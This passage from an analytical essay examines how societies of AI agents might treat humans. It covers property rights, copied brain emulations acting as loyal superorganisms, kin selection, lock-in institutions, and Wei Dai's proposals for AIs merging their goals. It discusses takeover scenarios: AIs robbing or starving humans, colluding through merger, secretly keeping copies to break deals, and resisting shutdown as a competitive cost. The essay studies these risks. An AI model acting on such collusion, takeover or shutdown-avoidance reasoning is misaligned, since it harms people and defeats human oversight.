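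which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. If *d* is 0.1%, trade is worth 3,000 in all and attacking is better, however long the game might last. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold means little, but agents would need to be confident that trade with humans will continue.

That depends on whether humans still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs become better at everything. They compare such an AI to a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. An AI that is short of computer chips might hire humans for the same reason, since people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, however, it competes with people for it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive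 to seize the power supply and let people starve.

The main limitation of Salib and Goldstein's game, when applied to a society of agents, is that it has only one AI player. They defend this by arguing that copies of a system with identical goals might act as one. Assadi's argument instead requires a population of AIs that worry about what the others might do to them. Salib and Goldstein's game can protect humans from AIs that act together, but only if the humans are useful. Assadi's argument might protect humans who have nothing to offer, but only if the AIs are divided. Neither protects humans who have nothing to offer from AIs that act together.

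### The city run by mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole approach in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and require the human residents to obey them. The mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. Nobody can predict when or how this arrangement would collapse, but Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that the humans would end up with nearly all the power.

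They add that people never respected the property of the dodo, and until fairly recently often ignored the property of humans from other cultures. An AI that robbed humans would not necessarily look like a thief to other AIs, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer will steal from the neighbours. AIs might even inspect one another's minds to check that a partner who robs humans would not rob AIs.

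The mice are a weak comparison in one respect, because they cannot understand ownership or complain to a court. But neither can infants or people with severe dementia, and courts still protect their property. Trustees manage it for them, and other people punish a trustee who steals, so its safety doesn't depend on the owner's strength. However, AIs might lack people's motives for protecting it. Everyone has been a child and most people expect to grow old, so they may protect such property out of sympathy or because they expect to need the same protection themselves.

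Assadi argues that people don't trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. If they could, people would pay them to clean the insides of pipes, an example he borrows from the researcher Katja Grace. Humans can understand offers, even if AIs organise themselves in ways humans can't understand. An ice cream seller on the beach probably doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure, and Amazon still doesn't take his ice cream. But the seller and Amazon's managers are all human and answer to the same courts, so this example cannot show how a more capable kind of agent would treat a less capable one.

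Filan raised the case of pigs. People who fear being at the mercy of AIs mostly don't treat pigs well, though they might be expected to do so to set a good precedent. Assadi agreed that this was "not how it's turning out", but replied that animals don't observe a rule against killing, so there is nothing to reciprocate. He added that until recently few people had imagined that anything might succeed them, whereas AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. This is a reasonable answer about pigs, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the hen, because an AI may fear its successors and still believe that they will treat AIs as owners and humans as livestock.

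### When a few members are very strong

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a commitment by nearly everyone to side with the victim whenever one party tries to dominate another. The commitment holds only while no member is stronger than the rest combined. Constitutional checks among humans rely on this condition. No president can personally defeat an army, so one who wants to rob a minority needs thousands of people to carry out the orders, any of whom may refuse. An AI that controlled most of the world's computing power might not need anyone's obedience.

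A few very strong members could be almost as dangerous as one. If three agents were as powerful as everyone else combined, they could plot a takeover far more easily than millions could. But the essay also argues that the powerless can be safe if there are many powerful agents, because plotters would have to recruit many of them without anyone reporting the plot. On this view, the number of powerful agents matters more than how much more powerful they are than humans.

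Filan described another way for order to break down. Suppose each AI has a 0.5% chance of trying to rob humans, perhaps through a mistake, and that one robbery makes the next more likely. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 63%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and hoped that AIs would police one another. They could if each was weak compared with the rest, but not if one could succeed alone. Even with AI property rights, he put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10%, largely because a single AI might outgrow all the others. Without those rights, he thought the risk was perhaps twice as high.

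### Who would be next?

How much agents fear being robbed next depends on where they expect robbery to stop. Suppose that humans and nine groups of AIs each own 10 units of property. If the nine groups rob the humans and share the proceeds equally, each will have about 11.1. If a group expects to lose everything later with probability *p*, it can expect to keep 11.1 × (1 − *p*), which is more than its original 10 only if *p* is below 10%.

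In this simple case the threshold always equals humans' share of all property. If humans owned 1%, a chance of just over 1% of being robbed next would be enough to deter a group from robbing them. This supports Assadi's argument, because humans' share would probably fall as AIs grew richer. The example leaves out losses from fighting and anything a group might gain from later robberies.

Robbery may also reduce the value of what the AIs already own, for example if humans owe them money or hold shares in the same companies. Three cases with invented numbers show how much depends on the dividing line and on these ties:

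| Situation | Chance of being next | Loss through shared business | Expected property after robbery | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line, separate holdings | 1% | 0% | 11.0 | Rob |
| Unclear line, separate holdings | 20% | 0% | 8.9 | Keep the peace |
| Clear line, shared holdings | 1% | 15% | 9.4 | Keep the peace |

If the line between humans and agents is clear, all nine groups of agents gain by robbing humans, even though every group owns and values property. The line is clear if agents can easily tell who is human and see no similar division among themselves. It is not clear if the rule seems to be that the strong may rob the weak, because most groups are weaker than some other group and may fear being robbed next. Not every group has to be afraid for this to protect humans. If power is proportional to property and a robbery needs more than half of the total power, five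 groups can prevent it by refusing to take part.

Roughly similar situations to both have occurred among humans. White settlers in Georgia could be confident that a state that took land from Cherokees would not take theirs, because they differed from the Cherokees in race and nationality. In Portugal, the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. According to a historian whom Salib and Goldstein quote, it concentrated on converts and their descendants, many of them wealthy, but it also damaged trade well beyond that group. Creditors could not recover loans to a merchant in prison, so foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general. Merchants in Portugal could be less sure of escaping suspicion than white Georgians could be of keeping their land, and creditors lost money even when nobody suspected them.

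The difference between humans and AIs is closer to the Georgian boundary, since it is visible and permanent. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that such an obvious division could make one robbery look like a special case with no implications for anyone else. The essay therefore recommends a wide variety of AIs, including mixtures of human and machine, and ordinary trade and friendship between humans and AIs. It strongly advises against separate legal systems for the two groups. Assadi adds that denying AIs all rights would itself create a division by giving them a shared grievance against humans. He asks why coalitions should form along that division when mixed groups of humans and AIs could compete with one another.

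Groups that include both humans and agents are plausible while the two work in the same firms. After that, much depends on whether agents expect to become obsolete. If each generation of AIs must eventually live on its savings, every agent will one day be obsolete, and robbing obsolete humans would set a precedent that endangers the agents too. Filan suggested that AIs might avoid obsolescence because developers could design them for easy upgrades, which evolution did not do for human brains. Assadi replied that people might be upgraded too. But if upgrades work well for AIs and poorly for people, agents could rob only owners who can no longer be upgraded, and few agents would have reason to fear being robbed next.

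## Brain emulations, copying and the absence of death

An agent that fears being robbed next must care about its own fate in particular, as people usually do. An agent with a thousand identical copies might not, if the copies can achieve what it wants without it. Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman, who writes on the risks of AI, argued about a society of such agents long before companies had AI agents to deploy. They were discussing brain emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains. An emulation could do a person's work, and anyone with the file could copy it. Because emulations would have human minds, the dispute helps show how much of social science depends on people having one body and one life each.

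### An economy of copies

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumed that brain emulations, or "ems", become cheap to make, and used standard economics and social science to forecast how they would live. Much of the book depends on his forecast of wages. Suppose an em earns $10 an hour and the computer it runs on costs $1 an hour. Anyone who runs another copy makes $9 an hour, so people keep adding copies until competition pushes the wage down towards the cost of the computer. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times that cost once ems of 1,000 different people compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. He notes that most people before the industrial era also lived near subsistence.

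Copies that last less than a day would do most of the work. An em would make one in the morning, give it a task that takes perhaps an hour, and let it end or retire by evening. This would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the em would learn nothing from its copy's work. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of such a copy as something they chose not to remember, and would not call it death.

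For common jobs, employers would copy whole teams at once. The members would work together, mostly socialise with one another, and end or retire together. Each em would also belong to a clan, Hanson's word for all the copies of one original person. He expects ems to trust their clan more than people trust their families or even an identical twin. Clans would therefore raise money, accept liability for their members, bargain over wages and try to keep members from competing with one another.

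Hanson does not expect this trust to extend between clans. He forecasts that shifting coalitions of clans will fight for control of firms and cities, spend heavily on lobbying, and practise favouritism worse than today's nepotism. War would remain possible. The ems' poverty would make it more likely, though their greater age would make it less likely, and even ems with no fear of death would fear the destruction war would cause. Most of this resembles human politics, with clans in place of families.

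### How loyal copies could win

Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour superorganisms, a much less familiar kind of group. Their members act for the group even when this ends their own existence, as worker ants do.

Shulman starts with what an owner could gain by deleting copies. People work far better at some times than at others, so an owner could save an em when it is rested and alert, run a copy for an hour, delete it and start again from the same saved state. Shulman thinks this might multiply output on short tasks several times over. The owner could also teach a million copies by different methods, use the best pupils as the template for the next round and delete the others. An em that cared about its own survival would rather escape than be deleted, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion.

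Loyalty would be fairly easy to check, because copies start with the motives of the version they come from. A group could put copies through staged situations, inspect their software and keep a version that passed. Experience might change a copy's loyalties, so the group would delete each copy after a limited time and replace it with a fresh one.

Shulman expects that some people would make willing members without being altered. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might regard deletion as death and still accept it, as some soldiers accept death for their country. Even a selfish em has a reason to encourage loyalty among its copies. If it is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, it will want them to care about each other.

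Low wages would then make a small advantage decisive. Suppose an hour of computing costs $1, and in that hour an ordinary em produces work worth $1 and a loyal one produces work worth $1.10. The loyal group can pay $1.05 for computing, and at that price ordinary ems can no longer afford to exist. A government could forbid superorganisms, but if economies double every few weeks, a country that allowed them would soon be far richer and better armed than one that didn't.

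In a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to AI programs in general. The first half of the argument fits AI agents better than it fits emulations. Companies already start agents from fixed weights and end them when a task is finished, and they don't have to find unusually selfless people to copy. The second half fits less well, because if every company's agents accept deletion, no company gains an advantage from it. Accepting deletion also doesn't make agents loyal to one another, since an agent may accept it simply because it cares about nothing beyond its task.

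### Hamilton's rule

Shulman compared his superorganisms to insect colonies and to the cells of a body. Biologists explain self-sacrifice in such groups with a rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, sets it out. Natural selection favours helping another individual if

*rB* > *C*

where *C* is what the helper loses in reproduction, *B* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Suppose that helping costs an animal 10 offspring and brings the recipient 15. For a full sibling *r* is 0.5, so the benefit counts as 7.5, and selection works against helping. For a clone *r* is 1, the benefit counts as the full 15, and selection favours it.

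Relatedness is easy to misunderstand. It measures how much likelier the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the helper's version of a gene, so it depends on who else is in the population. *Sperm Sociality*, an article on cooperation among sperm, gives the example of a gene with two equally common versions. Two strangers then have a 50% chance of matching and two sisters have a 75% chance. The sisters are halfway between the strangers and a certain match:

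*r* = (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

The same formula gives odd results for software. If 90% of agents run one model and agents meet at random, nine out of ten agents that a copy of that model meets will also be copies. Yet *r* is zero, because a copy is no more likely than any other agent to meet a copy. If every agent runs the same model, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Selection then has no competing type to favour or eliminate, and the rule makes no prediction.

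Hamilton's rule can apply to machines. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food to a wall. A robot could keep the reward for itself or share it among the other seven. The researchers varied relatedness (*r*) by changing the proportion of clones in each group, and over 500 generations the more successful robots passed on their genomes more often. Sharing spread whenever *r* was greater than the ratio of cost to benefit. The clones came to share through many generations of selection, not by recognising one another. Their controllers could not remember past encounters, and in the first generation clones behaved as arbitrarily as strangers did.

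Developers train AI models rather than breeding them like this, and customers choose whether to use them, so the traits that spread are those that training rewards and buyers like. An agent that gives up its run to help a copy does not gain descendants by doing so, unless someone responds by running more copies of its model. Its aims also come partly from its instructions, so two runs of one model may bargain against each other for different owners, even though they are the equivalent of genetic clones.

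Engineers who apply the rule to teams of robots therefore base relatedness on goals instead of genes. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines relatedness by the robots' tasks and goals, and *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) lets it reflect shared objectives or each robot's importance to the team. This is a sensible way to design helpful robots, but because the designers choose *r*, the rule no longer predicts what agents will do when nobody has designed them to help.

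### What shared values leave unsolved

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, Hanson accepted that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much", and thought keeping values the same could take a lot of resources. Evolution and human organisations have both produced strong loyalty in small groups and much weaker loyalty in large ones. Members of a team or firm share values more closely than members of a nation do. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart, and somebody has to find and correct the differences.

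Shulman's remedy was to keep returning to one tested version, which Hanson thought would slow innovation. Copies that spend months in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine what they learn in one mind. The version that does best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist.

Animals with identical genes also have problems that their common interests don't solve. For *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids*, Uematsu, Yang and Foster (2025) watched aphids in Taiwan butt one another for feeding sites on bamboo leaves. Of the 75 duelling pairs whose genes they tested, 42 were clones, which have no genetic reason to compete. The duels lasted about three minutes and caused no injuries, and the older aphid won 50 of the 60 duels between aphids of different ages. The researchers think the aphids duel to find out which of them would contribute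 more offspring if it had the site, which even clones don't know until they test each other.

*To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* describes a simulation of hunters that could catch hares alone or stags in pairs. The researchers paired each hunter with its own clone and started with a population that hunted only hares. Relatedness helped, but the population evolved cooperation in only 4 of 30 runs. Two clones gain equally from a stag, but they still have to go after the same one at the same time.

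Hanson thinks ems could get most of Shulman's gains through property rights, contracts and trade. An em could agree before copying itself that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Ems would need property law anyway to protect them from theft by other clans, and applying the same law within a clan would take little extra effort. This proposal is weak because someone must enforce the contract against a copy with nothing left to lose. Hanson allows for some selection of ems that accept these deals peacefully, so he still relies partly on loyalty.

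Shulman's paper contains a partial answer to the objection about scale. Two superorganisms that distrust each other could form inspection teams with members from both sides, and regularly return the inspectors to a saved state so they could not take military secrets home. That might extend cooperation across the world. But the inspectors would keep the peace by looking for and reporting violations, as institutions do among people who do not share values, so Hanson seems to be right that shared values mostly help within a group.

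Whether copies cooperate also depends on what they value. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that ems who all put the individual first would not form much of a superorganism. Such copies could fight over a single computer even though they had the same character.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, described a looser kind of group in *AGIs as collectives*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Ngo expected developers to copy any such system many times and put the copies in contact. He compared the result to humanity, which has far more power over chimpanzees than any one clever person would have alone. He thought the copies could develop different goals even if they started out identical, so he expected a collective to pursue goals less single-mindedly than one AI of equal ability.

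Ngo warned that competition among the members of a collective could make the whole group more dangerous, just as competition among companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. Developers might also struggle to retrain a group copied from a single AI, because they could not easily tell which member had caused a failure. For example, if one agent's attempts to learn a skill disrupt the others, the poor results may teach it to stop trying.

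### Politics without natural death

A person's death ends a mind, a career and a set of memories at once, but an AI agent's run may end within minutes while its weights stay in storage and its notes pass to the next run. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it publicly releases for as long as the company exists. Several patterns in political history depend on death, and they do not all change in the same way for AI agents.

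Monarchies often fell into civil war when a ruler died without a clear heir. The Inca war that Pizarro exploited began this way, and the death of the childless Charles II of Spain in 1700 led to more than a decade of war in Europe. Rules of inheritance helped keep monarchies stable. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell's *Delivering Stability* (2014), a study of 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, found that rulers lost their thrones less often where the eldest son inherited.

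An AI's office need never be vacant, since a stored copy can resume the job with the same skills and aims. But if two copies are started from the same file, both have records of holding the office and neither has the better claim to it. An owner can pick one, while AIs without an owner would need a rule that all of them accept, much as monarchies needed rules of succession.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, imagines that Stalin had been able to copy himself in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. Its survival would also depend on what the copies wanted. Stalin had many colleagues killed because he suspected them of disloyalty, and a copy that wanted to rule personally would have had good reason to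 suspect the others.

Death also removes people who hold on to old ideas. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die, and Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found some support for this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). After eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. MacAskill suspects that moral progress may work similarly.

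AI agents can be replaced without dying. Companies release new models and customers abandon the old ones, usually much faster than one human generation replaces another. Even Hanson's ems grow inflexible and have to retire after a few centuries of experience. But turnover changes a society's values only if the new agents have different values from the old ones. Parents have limited control over their children's opinions, whereas developers who could choose a new model's values precisely could pass on their own, and rulers would have a strong reason to do the same.

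Execution deters people because they have only one life. Suppose a copy due to end tonight can steal computing time worth 20 to its clan, with a 30% chance of getting caught. Threatening to delete the copy would do almost nothing to deter it. A fine of 100 on the clan would cost 30 on average, which is more than the theft brings in. The fine works if the copy cares about its clan, and Hanson's clans are liable for their members, so they could be made to pay. An agent that cared only about its current task would ignore the fine, but it might be deterred by the threat of a shutdown that left the task unfinished.

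Shulman extends the problem to war by imagining a surprise attack that would destroy an enemy completely, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. People who value their lives would not dare to attack. A superorganism might, because it could replace its lost members as it built new hardware. If that hardware doubled every three weeks, the group would grow from a tenth of its former size back to full strength in about ten weeks. But Shulman's example has only two powers. A third could attack during those ten weeks, so even a superorganism that did not fear death would have reason to worry about its other rivals.

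### Institutions that store their founders

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could make some institutions last almost indefinitely. As MacAskill summarises their design, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it. The power then puts the police and the army under AIs that obey the constitution, and stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. Because AIs that keep learning might drift from their original goals, the government reloads the first version from time to time to ask it what the constitution means and check the current ones against it.

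This design avoids one of Hanson's objections because the government stores the whole mind. He doubted that anyone could easily separate a large mind's values from the rest of it. But a reloaded founder would know nothing about events after its file was saved. Someone would have to brief it on decades or centuries of change, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence its judgment.

A forecaster judging by past institutions would expect one that relies on stored and copied minds to change or collapse too. MacAskill answers that past institutions changed for reasons that may disappear. Their founders died and could not fix the values of the next generation, subjects rebelled, new technology upset plans, and foreign rivals interfered. He is right to argue from causes, but storing and copying minds directly addresses only some of these causes. Foreign rivals stop mattering only if one power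 dominates the world or defence becomes much easier than attack, and technology stops causing upheavals only when there is little left to discover. Until then, an institution that cannot change may lose to more adaptable rivals.

### Scarcity, information and self-interest

The economist Bryan Caplan's main objection to Hanson's forecasts concerned the ems' motives. Writing on Econlib (2016), he argued that without moral or legal barriers, self-interested owners would copy docile people and treat them as slaves. He thought the only selfish reason not to do this was that employers don't know how much a worker can do, and that copying would let them find out. An employer could run a few dozen copies, offer them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve and then demand as much from all the others. Hanson allows in his book that slavery is possible, but argues that ems' low wages would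 leave little profit in owning them.

Caplan then checked a sample of the book's claims and judged about 80% of them wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside a few claims that he thought Caplan had misread or not really judged, and counted 12 disagreements out of 19. Six of these came from Caplan's belief that ems would be completely obedient, and so would never choose their own groups or disagree with one another. Hanson objected that the most productive people he knows are nothing like that, and that Caplan had cited no research to the contrary.

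The sample is small and Hanson did the counting, but it suggests which forecasts depend on ems' motives. The forecast of low wages depends only on computers being scarce and owners wanting a profit, so it holds whether ems are ambitious or servile. The same reasoning should apply to AI agents wherever owners can add copies freely and compete to sell their work.

Copying solves some information problems but not others. An owner can learn a lot about an agent by testing its copies, which no employer can do with a person. But a million copies that start with the same knowledge still don't know whether a new product will sell, or which of them has found the best way to do a job. They have to find out and tell one another, so social science about prices, organisations and specialisation remains useful.

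Arguments from self-interest need more care, because a person who takes a risk is usually the one who suffers if it goes wrong, and this may not hold for agents. A forecaster has to ask whose interest matters: that of a single run, all the copies of a model, or the owner. For example, agents that don't mind being deleted could still fear being robbed next, because a clan of copies that cares about its total stock of computers has reason to fear other clans.

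## Merging, and why treaties between states may be a poor guide

Two states that sign a treaty remain separate, so either can break it later. This creates a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but neither can trust the other to keep it. Hostages, alliances and courts are ways to manage the problem without eliminating it. Two AIs might be able to eliminate it by merging into one.

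### Trade or merge

The idea goes back to Wei Dai's mailing-list message *trade or merge?* (2008), which starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs, but for as long as the merged company exists, it bears higher agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff serve themselves instead of the owners.

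Two AIs could instead build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and then give it everything they know and own. Dai thought this would involve no lasting agency costs, because the successor would have no private aims. Each parent would only need to check, during construction, that the successor would pursue the agreed goal. Dai expected this to be much easier than checking what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. Minds that could not merge might each rewrite their own goals to match, with a trusted third party to check the result. That process might stop when two groups remained, because nobody would be left to be the third party.

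In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai used this argument against Hanson's hope of peace under a shared law. AIs that can merge would have "no reason to use laws" among themselves, so preserving human legal institutions to protect people's property would probably be futile.

Assadi's argument relies on the fear of being robbed next. Merging would also remove that fear, because the successor's goal would already include each parent's aims. Humans would be safe only if that goal also gave them some weight. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that such bargains inevitably reflect the parties' power, so a weak party can expect little.

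### What the successor would maximise

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the AI prefers. If the parents' functions are *U*₁ and *U*₂, the successor chooses whatever has the highest expected value of

*wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂

where *w* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the first parent's goals count.

The reason for using a weighted sum is that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parents' expected utilities. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one parent without being worse for the other, so two AIs that settled for anything less would miss a chance to help one without hurting the other. Each possible policy is a point on a graph whose axes are the two parents' expected utilities. The parents can also choose between two policies by lottery, which makes every point on the line between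 them available, so the available points form a shape with no dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge of this shape, where one can draw a straight line through it that has the whole shape on one side. All points on that line have the same weighted sum, for weights that depend on its slope, and no available point has a higher one.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a proof along these lines. The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar result in 1955. As Pivato and Tchouante (2024) state his result, a planner who maximises expected utility and respects unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted average of the individuals' utilities.

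Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of some resource, and each one's utility is the square root of its share, so each extra unit adds less utility than the last. A weight *w* of 0.5 gives each AI 50 units, and a weight of 0.6 gives the first about 69. They can agree on any split by adjusting *w*.

This fails if each AI values only its own share and values every unit equally. If the first AI gets *x* units, the successor maximises

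*wx* + (1 − *w*)(100 − *x*) = 100(1 − *w*) + (2*w* − 1)*x*

When *w* is more than one half, the sum rises with *x*, so the first AI gets all 100 units. When *w* is less than one half, the second AI gets them all. At exactly one half, the sum is 50 for every split, so nothing determines which split the successor chooses, and no weight makes it choose 60–40.

LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes a well-known description of merging by the blogger Scott Alexander. One AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, another wants to fill it with thumbtacks, and both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Alexander suggests that they replace themselves with a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. But if each AI values every additional unit of its product as much as the last, a successor that puts a weight of 0.6 on paperclips and 0.4 on thumbtacks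 would make no thumbtacks.

One proposed remedy is to choose the weight at random. The parents bargain over a probability instead of a weight, and agree, for example, that *w* will be 1 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. The first AI then gets 60 units on average and the second gets 40. An AI that values every unit equally doesn't care whether it gets 60 units for certain or a 60% chance of 100, so the lottery is worth as much to each parent as the split. However, the parents should hand over their resources before they learn the result, because otherwise the loser would have a reason to back out.

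Multiplying the utilities instead of adding them also works. *Total utilitarianism is fine*, an essay on combining people's interests, notes that a geometric mean can pick out any point on a straight frontier. A successor that maximises *x*^0.6 × (100 − *x*)^0.4, where *x* is the first AI's share, gives that AI exactly 60 units. But the successor would refuse some gambles that both parents would accept. Suppose it could swap the certain split for a lottery that gives 120 units to the first AI with 60% probability and to the second with 40%. Each parent's expected share would rise by a fifth, but the successor would value either result at zero because one parent gets nothing.

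The problem is also smaller when resources differ. Suppose 50 of the units are worth 2 each to the first AI and 1 each to the second, while the other 50 are worth 1 and 2. If the successor gives each parent's values a weight between one third and two thirds, it allocates to each parent the kind of unit that parent values more, and both get 100. Dividing each kind equally would give each parent 75. Alexander similarly argues for merging over a treaty that gives each side half the universe, since a merged AI can put every resource to its best use without trade.

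The same arithmetic is discouraging for a weak party. If humans had a weight of 1% in such a merger, the successor would give them a resource only if they valued it more than 99 times as much as the other side did.

### When rational AIs refuse to merge

Less than two months after the original proposal, Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) described two rational AIs that would refuse to merge into a rational successor. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same preference for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both would fail if, for example, they fought a ruinous war or took half the universe each.

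A successor that added up the two utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed. If it had an 80% chance of achieving the paperclip goal and a 79% chance of achieving the staple goal, it would make paperclips every time, and the staple AI, knowing this, would refuse to merge. A coin toss between the goals would benefit both parents, giving each about a 40% chance of success. But in standard decision theory a coin toss is worth the average of its two results, so a rational successor can never prefer it to the better result. The parents can avoid this problem by arranging a random draw to set the weight, because the successor then pursues the goal it has been given.

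In Dai's second example, the two parent AIs want the same thing but have different beliefs. They find a safe with a combination lock. Each attempt to open it costs $1, which they could otherwise spend on something worth 2 to them, and the contents are worth 3 to each. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. On its own, each would try its guess, because the expected value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 45%. An attempt would have an expected value of 1.35, so the successor would try neither combination, and both parents would refuse to create it.

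Critch and Russell worked out what a successor should do when its parents hold different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If they agree to split it, each gets 20. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch and Russell prove that no agent that gives each person a fixed weight can carry out this second plan. The agent has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the agent observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the cake.

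In effect, the parents are betting against each other, and one of them will end up with less influence than it expected. If their successor made ten observations, each of which one parent had thought twice as likely as the other had, the parents' weights would end up about 1,000 to one. AIs with very different beliefs might therefore agree to merge, each expecting to gain influence, and one could lose nearly all of its own.

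Despite this, AIs still have an incentive to merge. Dai took the examples to mean that AIs might not follow the standard theory of rationality, because that theory describes individuals and AIs may have to represent the beliefs and interests of groups.

### What stands in the way

The most basic objection is that present models have no explicit utility function to combine. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) argues that future AIs may not have one either, in which case merging their utility functions is hardly more plausible than merging two people's.

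Dai has replied that AIs could merge without writing their goals down as a formula. They could isolate the parts of each neural network that evaluate outcomes, and build a successor that optimises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If those parts were too entangled to isolate, Dai expected AIs with cleaner designs to be nearly as intelligent and to outcompete the others because they could merge. Even AIs without utility functions could negotiate and jointly design a successor whose values were a compromise between their own.

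The first reply is difficult in practice because two networks trained separately may not represent the world in the same terms or score it on the same scale. The second depends on how much less capable the cleaner design would be, which nobody knows. Jointly designing a successor is the most plausible of the three, but it loses much of the precision that made merging look better than a treaty. The parents would have to decide in advance how the successor should handle situations they had not foreseen, much as people do when they write a constitution.

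Bargaining also gives each AI a reason to misrepresent its goals. An AI could claim that anything less than a large share would make it furious, then rewrite itself so that an inspection would confirm this. Dai suggests basing the deal on each AI's original goals, perhaps using records of its training, which developers hold for today's models.

Both sides would also have to verify the successor and the handover. If they built the successor together, each could watch what went into it before transferring its resources and shutting down. But an AI could secretly keep a copy of itself and some computing power and use them later to break the deal, whereas a state that joins a union can't keep a hidden duplicate of its government.

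The successor might also turn out differently from what its makers intended. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, three AIs divide outer space 50–25–25 and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. Even after it is running, they are not entirely sure they gave it the right goals. The three AIs also continue to exist, so the arrangement is closer to a treaty with a purpose-built judge than to a merger.

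Finally, owners may not allow their agents to merge. Dai noted that an AI that lets a human shut down or change it and any successor seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't. Dai presented this as a competitive disadvantage that safety researchers should take into account. For present agents, human control is closer to a complete barrier to merging, because their owners or the companies that run the models control the weights, the computers and the bank accounts, so an agent has nothing of its own to hand over. Two firms that wanted a joint agent would sign a contract under ordinary law, so Dai's argument against Hanson applies only to AIs that control their own resources.

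### Larger firms without merged goals

Dai soon described another way for AIs to reduce coordination costs, which needs no utility functions and which owners might welcome. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) starts from the fact that many industries become more efficient as firms grow, for instance because they spread fixed costs over more output. Firms eventually stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to deal with one another, and a hundred form 4,950. Employees also hide information, and managers have to monitor them.

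Dai argues that if all the workers were copies of an AGI that shared the chief executive's aims, almost all of these internal costs would disappear and the firm could take over a much larger part of the economy. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not run everything. Some countries might therefore nationalise their industries and put them under a single AGI loyal to the leadership, which could let them outcompete countries that refused.

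A firm of copies is easier to imagine than a merger, since companies can already copy agents. However, Dai counts only the costs that come from differences in values. Hanson's objection to Shulman, that shared values leave other coordination problems unsolved, applies here too. Such a firm would therefore probably still have limits, though perhaps much higher ones.

Very large firms with human owners would still need courts to settle disputes with one another. But if one leader controlled the whole economy, human law would protect other people only as far as that leader allowed.

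### The union of 1707

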